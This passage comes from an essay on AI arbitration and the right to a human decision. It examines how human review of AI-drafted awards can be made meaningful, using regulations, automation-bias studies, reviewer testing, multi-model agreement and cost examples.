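Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role reversal serves further ends, which AI judges may be able to achieve without it. For example, if its purpose is to stop judges from imposing burdens they would never have to bear, the people subject to an AI judge could control its design and have the power to withdraw it.

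The objection is also weaker outside criminal law. Huq points out that mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it, so it can hardly support a right to a human decision. An arbitrator in a contract dispute usually has no power to forgive a debt. The Model Law lets parties expressly authorize her to do what seems fair, whatever the contract says, and parties who want that would have good reason to choose a person.

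The builder and the company also govern themselves more directly than a defendant facing a jury does, because they chose both the decision-maker and the rules. Their consent therefore answers most of the objection. It wouldn't in a criminal trial, where the state punishes someone who has little power to refuse the court.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Huq found no good basis for a general right to a human decision. He argued that machines often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that both can do. Human decisions aren't necessarily more dignified either, since an official who rushes through a welfare application may leave the applicant feeling worse than an impersonal program would. The state also doesn't always give reasons when humans decide.

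Huq's most difficult example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person checked the result and found the error. Huq replies that every system makes some mistakes, so the main question is whether the system itself was flawed. He also doubts that giving everyone a human decision would reduce total errors. After the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, one study found that differences between judges doubled. Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq tentatively proposes a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision".

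In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) also finds that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed at all of the several purposes he considers, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to protect human agency in other ways, because keeping a human in the loop is no longer enough.

Huq wrote about decisions that governments make in large numbers, such as bail and welfare decisions, and he excluded many disputes that now go to trial. He also thought machines were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or normative element. That limit made sense for the prediction tools of 2020 but is harder to defend now that language models can generate arguments about what is reasonable.

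His case against a general right is persuasive, but it gives someone like Taylor too little. A low error rate doesn't help her unless she can show that her own case was one of the errors. This matters even more in arbitration, where courts usually let mistakes stand. She needs a way to get the decision corrected, even if it is a better machine that corrects it.

The builder and the company don't need a general legal right to a human decision, because they can require one in their contract. If their clause names the engineer, the company can't replace her with an AI system by proving that the system is more accurate. The parties are entitled to prefer her without having to justify it. A legal right to a human decision would matter most to people like the phone customer, who can't negotiate for one.

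### What about people who never agreed?

An award can affect people who had no say in choosing the decision-maker. Suppose the AI system finds that the subcontractor who poured the warehouse floor did it in freezing weather. The award doesn't bind him, but the builder may stop hiring him because of it. He never agreed to the system and may not have had a chance to answer the accusation. A human arbitrator's finding could hurt him in the same way, and in either case the builder's consent can't justify that harm to him.

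A decision between two parties can also create a rule for many others. Fuller imagined a court holding a railway negligent because it had not built an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings on the line are no different, the ruling implies that they all need underpasses, and accidents during construction could kill more people than the underpasses save. The court hears no evidence about that risk because the case concerns one injured person and one crossing.

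A popular AI arbitrator could have this effect without setting any formal precedent. If one system decided 5,000 floor disputes a year and treated every hairline crack as a defect, builders would change how they pour and price floors. A varied group of human arbitrators would be less likely to all make the same mistake. Volokh notes that a single successful program might handle all the cases in a jurisdiction, which would also make it a much more rewarding target for hackers. Nobody would have consented to the combined effect of the decisions, even though each pair of companies agreed to have its own dispute decided this way.

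Private decisions can also deprive the public of new law. When a court resolves an unclear point about cracked floors, other builders can read the judgment and adjust. Huq observes that a machine-learning tool may refine how it decides without producing detailed guidance for anyone else, though he adds that other institutions could supply it. An arbitration provider could publish anonymized awards or explain publicly how its system interprets common clauses. Confidential human arbitration has the same drawback, but a cheap AI service could draw many more cases away from the courts.

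Courts never agreed to the arbitration clause, yet the winner may ask them to seize the loser's money. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's debate on AI awards ends by leaving it partly to those courts to decide how much human judgment to automate. A state can refuse to enforce an agreement even when both parties fully understood it. From 1845 until 2007, for example, English courts generally refused to enforce bets.

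If the builder sues on a plain contract, the judge can hold the company to its promise without treating the system as a tribunal. If he asks her to confirm an award, he is asking her to let its mistakes stand because someone has already judged the dispute. The company's consent can't prove that anyone, or anything, did, so she has her own reason to ask how the decision was made.

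## What kind of review would keep human oversight meaningful?

Human review of an AI decision is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, information, time and competence to change the result, and sometimes does change it. A reviewer's signature on an arbitration award doesn't prove any of this. In experiments, people caught most of an AI system's mistakes when they could check each point against the documents, but they relied on its answer more when they were in a hurry or saw it before the evidence. It therefore matters whether the reviewer reads the evidence before the AI's draft, and whether anyone measures how many errors she finds.

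### What would count as meaningful?

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision about an individual counts as solely automated unless a person played a meaningful part in making it. Anyone subject to a significant decision of this kind has a right to receive information about it, give their side, contest it and have a human intervene. These rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers specify cases that do or don't qualify.

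The same Act sets an easier test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An engineer who signs an AI system's draft without reading it has that opportunity, so her award would pass this test, but it would fail the stricter one because she took no meaningful part in the decision.

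The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains the stricter test in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under the draft, the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the discretion to alter the decision. The review has to happen before the decision takes effect, and in every case. Spot checks don't make human involvement meaningful in the decisions that go unchecked. The ICO (2026) closed its consultation on the draft on 29 May, so the final wording may differ.

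The Dutch regulator adds that reviewers should consider relevant factors the algorithm never received, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. To do that, reviewers need information beyond the system's summary.

These rules protect people, not companies, but the builder and the Singapore company could write the same standard into their clause. Each condition has a test that someone could apply after the award:

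- **Authority:** The rules let the engineer reject the draft, and she loses neither pay nor future appointments if she does.
- **Information:** The log shows that she opened the site diary and the expert report as well as the summary.
- **Time:** Her hours are plausible for a file of that size, and the provider limits how many cases she handles at once.
- **Competence:** She can judge a cracked floor without the system, and has found errors in test drafts.
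- **A record of changed results:** The provider publishes how often its reviewers change drafts, and how many known errors they find in tests.

Authority is the easiest condition to meet on paper. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases where it failed in practice. In Poland, employment advisers could override a system that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many officials processed automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Arbitrators are more independent than these officials, but a provider that controls appointments could stop choosing those who rewrite too many drafts.

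### How well do people catch AI mistakes?

In 2022, the technology policy scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that relied on people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people generally can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look safer than they are. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm.

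Much of the research at that time concerned tools that produced scores. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the number. A language model can give its sources along with its answer, which makes the answer easier to check.

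Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant never responded. The researchers taught 66 law students to check debt collection cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the claimant had sued in time. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Some were randomly assigned to work alone, and others saw an AI assistant's recommendations, each with a quotation or table from the case file.

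The assisted students were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right. In 18 cases, the creditor had asked for more than its complaint allowed. Assisted students caught this 94% of the time, compared with 61% for unaided students.

However, most of the gain came from the assistant rather than from the students' checking. Students and assistant together were only one to three percentage points more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, and about two points less accurate on the seventh. The task was also easier to check than the warehouse dispute. A student can confirm a payment date by reading one highlighted line, but nobody can tell who caused the cracks from a single line in the site diary.

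Human review without AI can also be poor. Research attorneys at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases spend about four minutes on each one. In a sample of 92 requests for default judgment, the researchers found six with defects serious enough to rule out judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on the requirements the researchers studied.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. The researchers randomly gave one group an AI assistant and training in how to use it, a second group the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and a third group only the general course. The results imply that districts with a median share of judges from the first group would resolve 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly. The targeted training steered judges towards using the assistant to improve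 and summarize text, and away from asking it open-ended legal questions whose answers are harder to verify.

That is encouraging evidence for AI-assisted decisions, but we can learn little from it about whether judges catch AI errors. The researchers measured quality by appeals and by the writing in the opinions. If a judge accepted a persuasive mistake and nobody appealed, these measures would not reveal it.

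Professionals may also fail to notice that a system is unfair. The EDPS describes a 2025 European study in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

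*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own field, while many of the others relied on online workers with little reason to be careful. An experienced engineer with a reputation to protect should therefore do better than the average participant. But in a 2023 study of 27 radiologists that the EDPS cites, accuracy fell significantly at every level of experience when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

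Good writing makes legal errors harder to spot. For *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), Polish adjudicators graded judgments that language models had written for a professional qualifying exam. They found "cardinal errors" in the professional prose and noted that a judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". Newer models probably make fewer errors. This helps the parties but makes reviewing duller, and someone who has just read fifty sound drafts may not read the next one carefully.

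### A thousand drafts with fifty errors

The number of errors that remain after review depends heavily on the reviewer. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 awards, and 50 of them contain an error that changes the result. A reviewer who catches 20% of these errors would miss 40, while one who catches 80% would miss 10.

| | Reviewer who catches 20% | Reviewer who catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 10 | 40 |
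| Wrong awards issued | 40 | 10 |
| Share of drafts changed | 1% | 4% |

Reviewers can also change drafts that were correct. If each reviewer wrongly changed 1% of the 950 correct drafts, she would add nine or ten errors. The weaker reviewer would then create about as many wrong awards as she prevented, while the stronger one would still cut the number of wrong awards from 50 to about 20.

The share of drafts a reviewer changes is a poor guide to what kind of reviewer a party has. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses officials who use AI, treats an official who never overrides the system as evidence of no meaningful oversight. That seems right over hundreds of cases. But a reviewer who changes 1% of drafts might be missing most of the errors, or might be catching every error a very good system makes. A high rate isn't reassuring either. The EDPS's *Checklist on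 human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) says that a system needing frequent intervention should not be in use until it is fixed.

An audit is a better way to compare reviewers. If outside experts examined a random 10% of the drafts each reviewer left unchanged, they could expect to find about four errors missed by the weaker reviewer and one missed by the stronger. With numbers this small, chance could hide the difference for a year or more.

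Testing reviewers with known errors is faster. In twenty faulty drafts, the weaker reviewer would find about four errors and the stronger about sixteen. The EDPS recommends planting errors regularly where this harms nobody. With the former parties' permission, an arbitration provider could add altered versions of closed cases to a reviewer's queue and withdraw them before anyone issued an award.

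The AAA is well placed to run such tests. Fewer than ten human arbitrators were available for its AI cases in late 2025, according to Bates and Torres-Fowler in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Er, Smiley and colleagues, 2025), so the AAA could measure each one's performance. But if 1,000 cases arrived in a year, each arbitrator would have to review more than a hundred.

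### What each form of review catches

An arbitrator can check a draft before signing it, and the parties, another arbitrator, a court or an auditor can also look for mistakes, at different stages and costs.

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties check the system's summary | Missing arguments, wrong dates, misread exhibits | A few hours for each side | Mistakes in the later analysis |
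| A human signs off before the award goes out | Visible mistakes in the draft | Anything from minutes to most of a full decision | Mistakes that look plausible to a hurried reader |
| The human records a provisional view before seeing the draft | Conclusions she would not have reached herself | The time to read the evidence properly | Mistakes that she and the system share |
| A fresh human hearing on request | Any mistake a party notices, including one of fact | A second proceeding | Mistakes nobody notices or can afford to contest |
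| An appeal to another arbitrator | Errors of law, and of fact if the clause allows | Another fee and more delay | Anything outside the agreed grounds |
| Court review | Fraud, unfair procedure, decisions beyond the mandate | Legal fees and often publicity | Most honest mistakes |
| Random audits | Patterns across cases, weak reviewers | Expert time on a sample | Most individual mistakes |
| Logs and frozen versions | Nothing directly, but an expert can use them to rerun the case | Storage, and disputes over access | Steps that nobody recorded |

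The AAA already lets the parties check the summary, which is easy and useful because they know the file best. But this check could also make the engineer less careful. Once both sides have approved the summary, she may feel no need to open the site diary, even though neither side has yet seen the system's conclusions.

#### A provisional view before the draft

Several experiments outside law suggest that the engineer should read the evidence first. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of product reviews swayed people more when they saw it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either order. If the same is true of arbitrators, reading the diary before the summary would reduce the summary's influence but not the diary's.

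Having reviewers form a provisional view before they see the AI's answer helps only partly, because people still move towards that answer. Pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) made their own estimates and later made new ones with AI advice. In their final estimates, they gave only slightly more weight to their own first assessment than to the advice, and the advice influenced them more under time pressure. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made an identification and then saw advice that contradicted it. The rate of switching to a wrong answer was 9.0% among members of the public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point.

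Judges are prone to anchoring even without AI. *Man and machine* (2026) lists it among the biases identified in decades of research on judges. An arbitrator who reads the builder's $90,000 invoice first already has an anchor before using any software.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists other remedies, including showing the reviewer a range instead of a single figure and requiring a reason for agreement as well as disagreement. The system could tell the engineer that repairs should cost between $10,000 and $20,000, and she would have to choose a figure, such as $15,000, herself. Agreement is the easier choice when only disagreement requires a reason, so if she accepted the system's finding on the cause of the cracks, she would write two sentences explaining why and cite the page that persuaded her.

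She does not need to do this for every point. The debt collection experiment suggests that a reviewer can safely see a recommendation immediately when she can verify it in seconds, as with a date or a sum. She should form her own view first on questions of judgment, such as who caused the cracks. Her dated notes on those questions would also help her award survive a challenge.

#### A fresh hearing on request

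A losing party has a stronger reason to look for mistakes than any reviewer does. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says that a person who contests an automated decision should get a qualified reviewer who has all the data the system used and considers any new evidence. The organization should track how often these reviews change the result.

An arbitrator's power normally ends once she issues a final award, so the timing of any review needs care. The clause could make the AI system's decision provisional, and final only if neither side asks for a hearing within, say, 30 days. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers, two lawyers writing in the collection by Er and colleagues, compare AI decisions to the quick interim rulings already common in construction. If AI decisions worked the same way, the company would pay the builder $75,000 now and could try to recover it later in a full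 arbitration.

If a hearing is free, almost every loser will ask for one. The builder and the company could agree that whoever asks for a hearing pays for it if the result is no better for them. That rule would be unfair to the phone customer, who might abandon a good $600 claim to avoid the risk of paying. In either case, the new arbitrator should not see the AI system's decision until she has reached a provisional view.

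### Can the parties ask a court to check the result?

*Hall Street v. Mattel* rules out a full court appeal under the Federal Arbitration Act's fast-track procedure. Such an appeal would seem to suit AI decisions, since the system could decide quickly and cheaply and a judge could correct its legal errors.

The Supreme Court left room for state law. California's highest court in 2008 and Texas's in 2011 allowed parties to agree that an arbitrator has no power to make legal errors, so that a state court can correct them. The builder and the company would need to draft the clause carefully and bring the case under state law. Neither state's approach would help if the system blamed the wrong party for the cracks, because that is a mistake of fact.

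*Hall Street* limits what courts do, so it doesn't stop the parties from adding a second arbitrator. Since 2013, the AAA has offered appeal rules for conventional awards. If both sides agree to use them, an appeal panel can consider serious errors of law and clearly mistaken findings of fact.

An appeal from an AI system's decision should go further on the facts. Appeal judges usually defer to the person who saw the witnesses, but a system that decides on documents alone has no such advantage, because the appeal arbitrator can read the same diary and expert report. The clause should therefore let her decide the disputed facts afresh, instead of asking only whether the system's finding was reasonable.

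### Would several models catch each other's mistakes?

In the debate on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Ast proposes running several independent models and requiring them to agree. This could reduce errors. Suppose three systems each pick the right winner 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent. All three are right in 72.9% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and exactly two are right in another 24.3% (3 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). The majority is therefore right 97.2% of the time, so 1,000 cases would produce about 28 wrong decisions, compared with 100 for a single system.

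The improvement depends entirely on the systems making independent mistakes. If all three fail on the same cases, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as one system alone. If they share half of their mistakes and the rest are independent, the majority is right about 94.2% of the time.

Ast's rule is stricter than a majority vote because he wants the models to converge. If their mistakes were independent, all three would agree in 730 of 1,000 cases and be wrong in one of those. A human could decide the other 270. If their mistakes were fully shared, they would agree in all 1,000 cases and be wrong in 100, and no human would see any of those 100. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, argues more generally that oversight depends on which outputs reach the reviewers as well as on how competent the reviewers are.

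Real models fall between these extremes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. But models can also disagree sharply on questions of judgment, as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about whether to break a contract.

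These were not arbitration cases, so a provider would have to measure how often its models fail together on disputes with known answers. It should choose models that rarely do, even if one of them is slightly less accurate alone. Each model should also work from the original documents. If all three read the same faulty summary, or the same scan with a missing page, they will share that mistake however different they are.

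### Should fully automated decisions have their own track?

*The Algorithmic Arbitrator*, published in the Journal of International Arbitration in 2026, proposes two tracks with different safeguards. On the AI-assisted track, human arbitrators remain fully responsible for the facts, the legal reasoning and the signed award. They may use AI to handle documents, translate, research and draft if they disclose this, give both sides equal access and control which version they use.

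On the AI-exclusive track, a certified system decides the merits. The article recommends this only for small pilots with numerous, highly structured, low-value disputes. The parties would have to consent explicitly, the provider would freeze the system's configuration and log its steps, and a human would check that the decision was lawful and the procedure was fair.

The article also proposes giving courts a file on how the AI was used. It would list the tools and versions, anything that went wrong, and anything about the output that nobody can explain. It would also contain sealed logs and digital fingerprints of the documents, which would reveal later tampering. The article acknowledges that such records can't show that a decision was right or that the log is complete. But a judge could use the file to check whether the system received the company's expert report, without reconsidering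 who should have won.

The proposal is sensible about records, but an AI-drafted award doesn't fit neatly on either track. If the engineer works through the evidence and reaches her own conclusions, her award belongs on the assisted track. If she only checks that the draft looks reasonable, the system has decided the merits and she has merely signed the award. Before they choose a track, the parties need to know which kind of review she will do.

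The other difficulty is that many low-value disputes are consumer disputes, where consent is weakest. The phone customer's $600 claim would suit the pilots, but a human who checked only legality and procedure would not correct a mistake about her bill. The first pilots should cover disputes over small invoices between businesses. Consumer cases should follow only if the customer can choose the procedure after the dispute arises and ask for a human decision if she loses.

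### When does review cost more than it saves?

Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath, also writing in the collection by Er and colleagues, describe the basic trade-off. An arbitrator who relies on the AI system without examining the evidence is more likely to make a mistake, but if she examines all of it herself, the system may not save any time or money.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the weaker reviewer spends one hour on each of the 1,000 drafts, the stronger reviewer spends six, and both charge $300 an hour. The stronger reviewer costs an extra $1,500 per case, or $1.5 million in total, and catches 30 more errors, so each extra error caught costs $50,000. That is worth the money if a typical error sends $90,000 to the wrong party, but not if it misprices a repair by $15,000.

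The saving depends on how long the engineer would take without AI. If she could decide a documents-only case in seven hours, a six-hour review saves one hour, and the provider's charge for the system could easily exceed the $300 saved. The parties might still want both the engineer and the system, because if the two make different mistakes, each can be used to correct the other. They would then be paying for accuracy, so the provider shouldn't advertise the service as cheap.

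A low fixed price also limits how careful the review can be. Even if the AAA kept none of its $2,500 fee, the money would cover just over eight hours of a reviewer's time at $300 an hour. That may be enough for a short file about one patch of floor. With 600 pages of site diary and two expert reports, the reviewer would have to accept a lower hourly rate or leave some of the file unread.

For the phone customer's $600 claim, six hours of review would cost three times the amount in dispute. It would be better to let the AI system decide, make its decision binding only on the company, and spend the money on human hearings for customers who ask for them. Since many customers won't ask, even when the system is wrong, outside experts should also audit a random sample of decisions and publish the error rate. If they find that the system misreads a particular charge, the company should correct every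 affected bill, including those of customers who never complained.

The $90,000 warehouse dispute is large enough to justify more review. Both sides would check the summary. The engineer would spend most of her time on the cause of the cracks and record her view of it before opening the draft. She could use the system's citations to verify dates and sums. Either side could then appeal to a second arbitrator on the facts or the law.

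If the whole warehouse had collapsed and $20 million were at stake, an arbitrator's fees would be small compared with the cost of a wrong decision. The engineer should then decide the case and write her draft before using the AI system to look for missed arguments, arithmetic errors and findings without evidence. A mistaken objection from the system would waste only the time she spent checking it.
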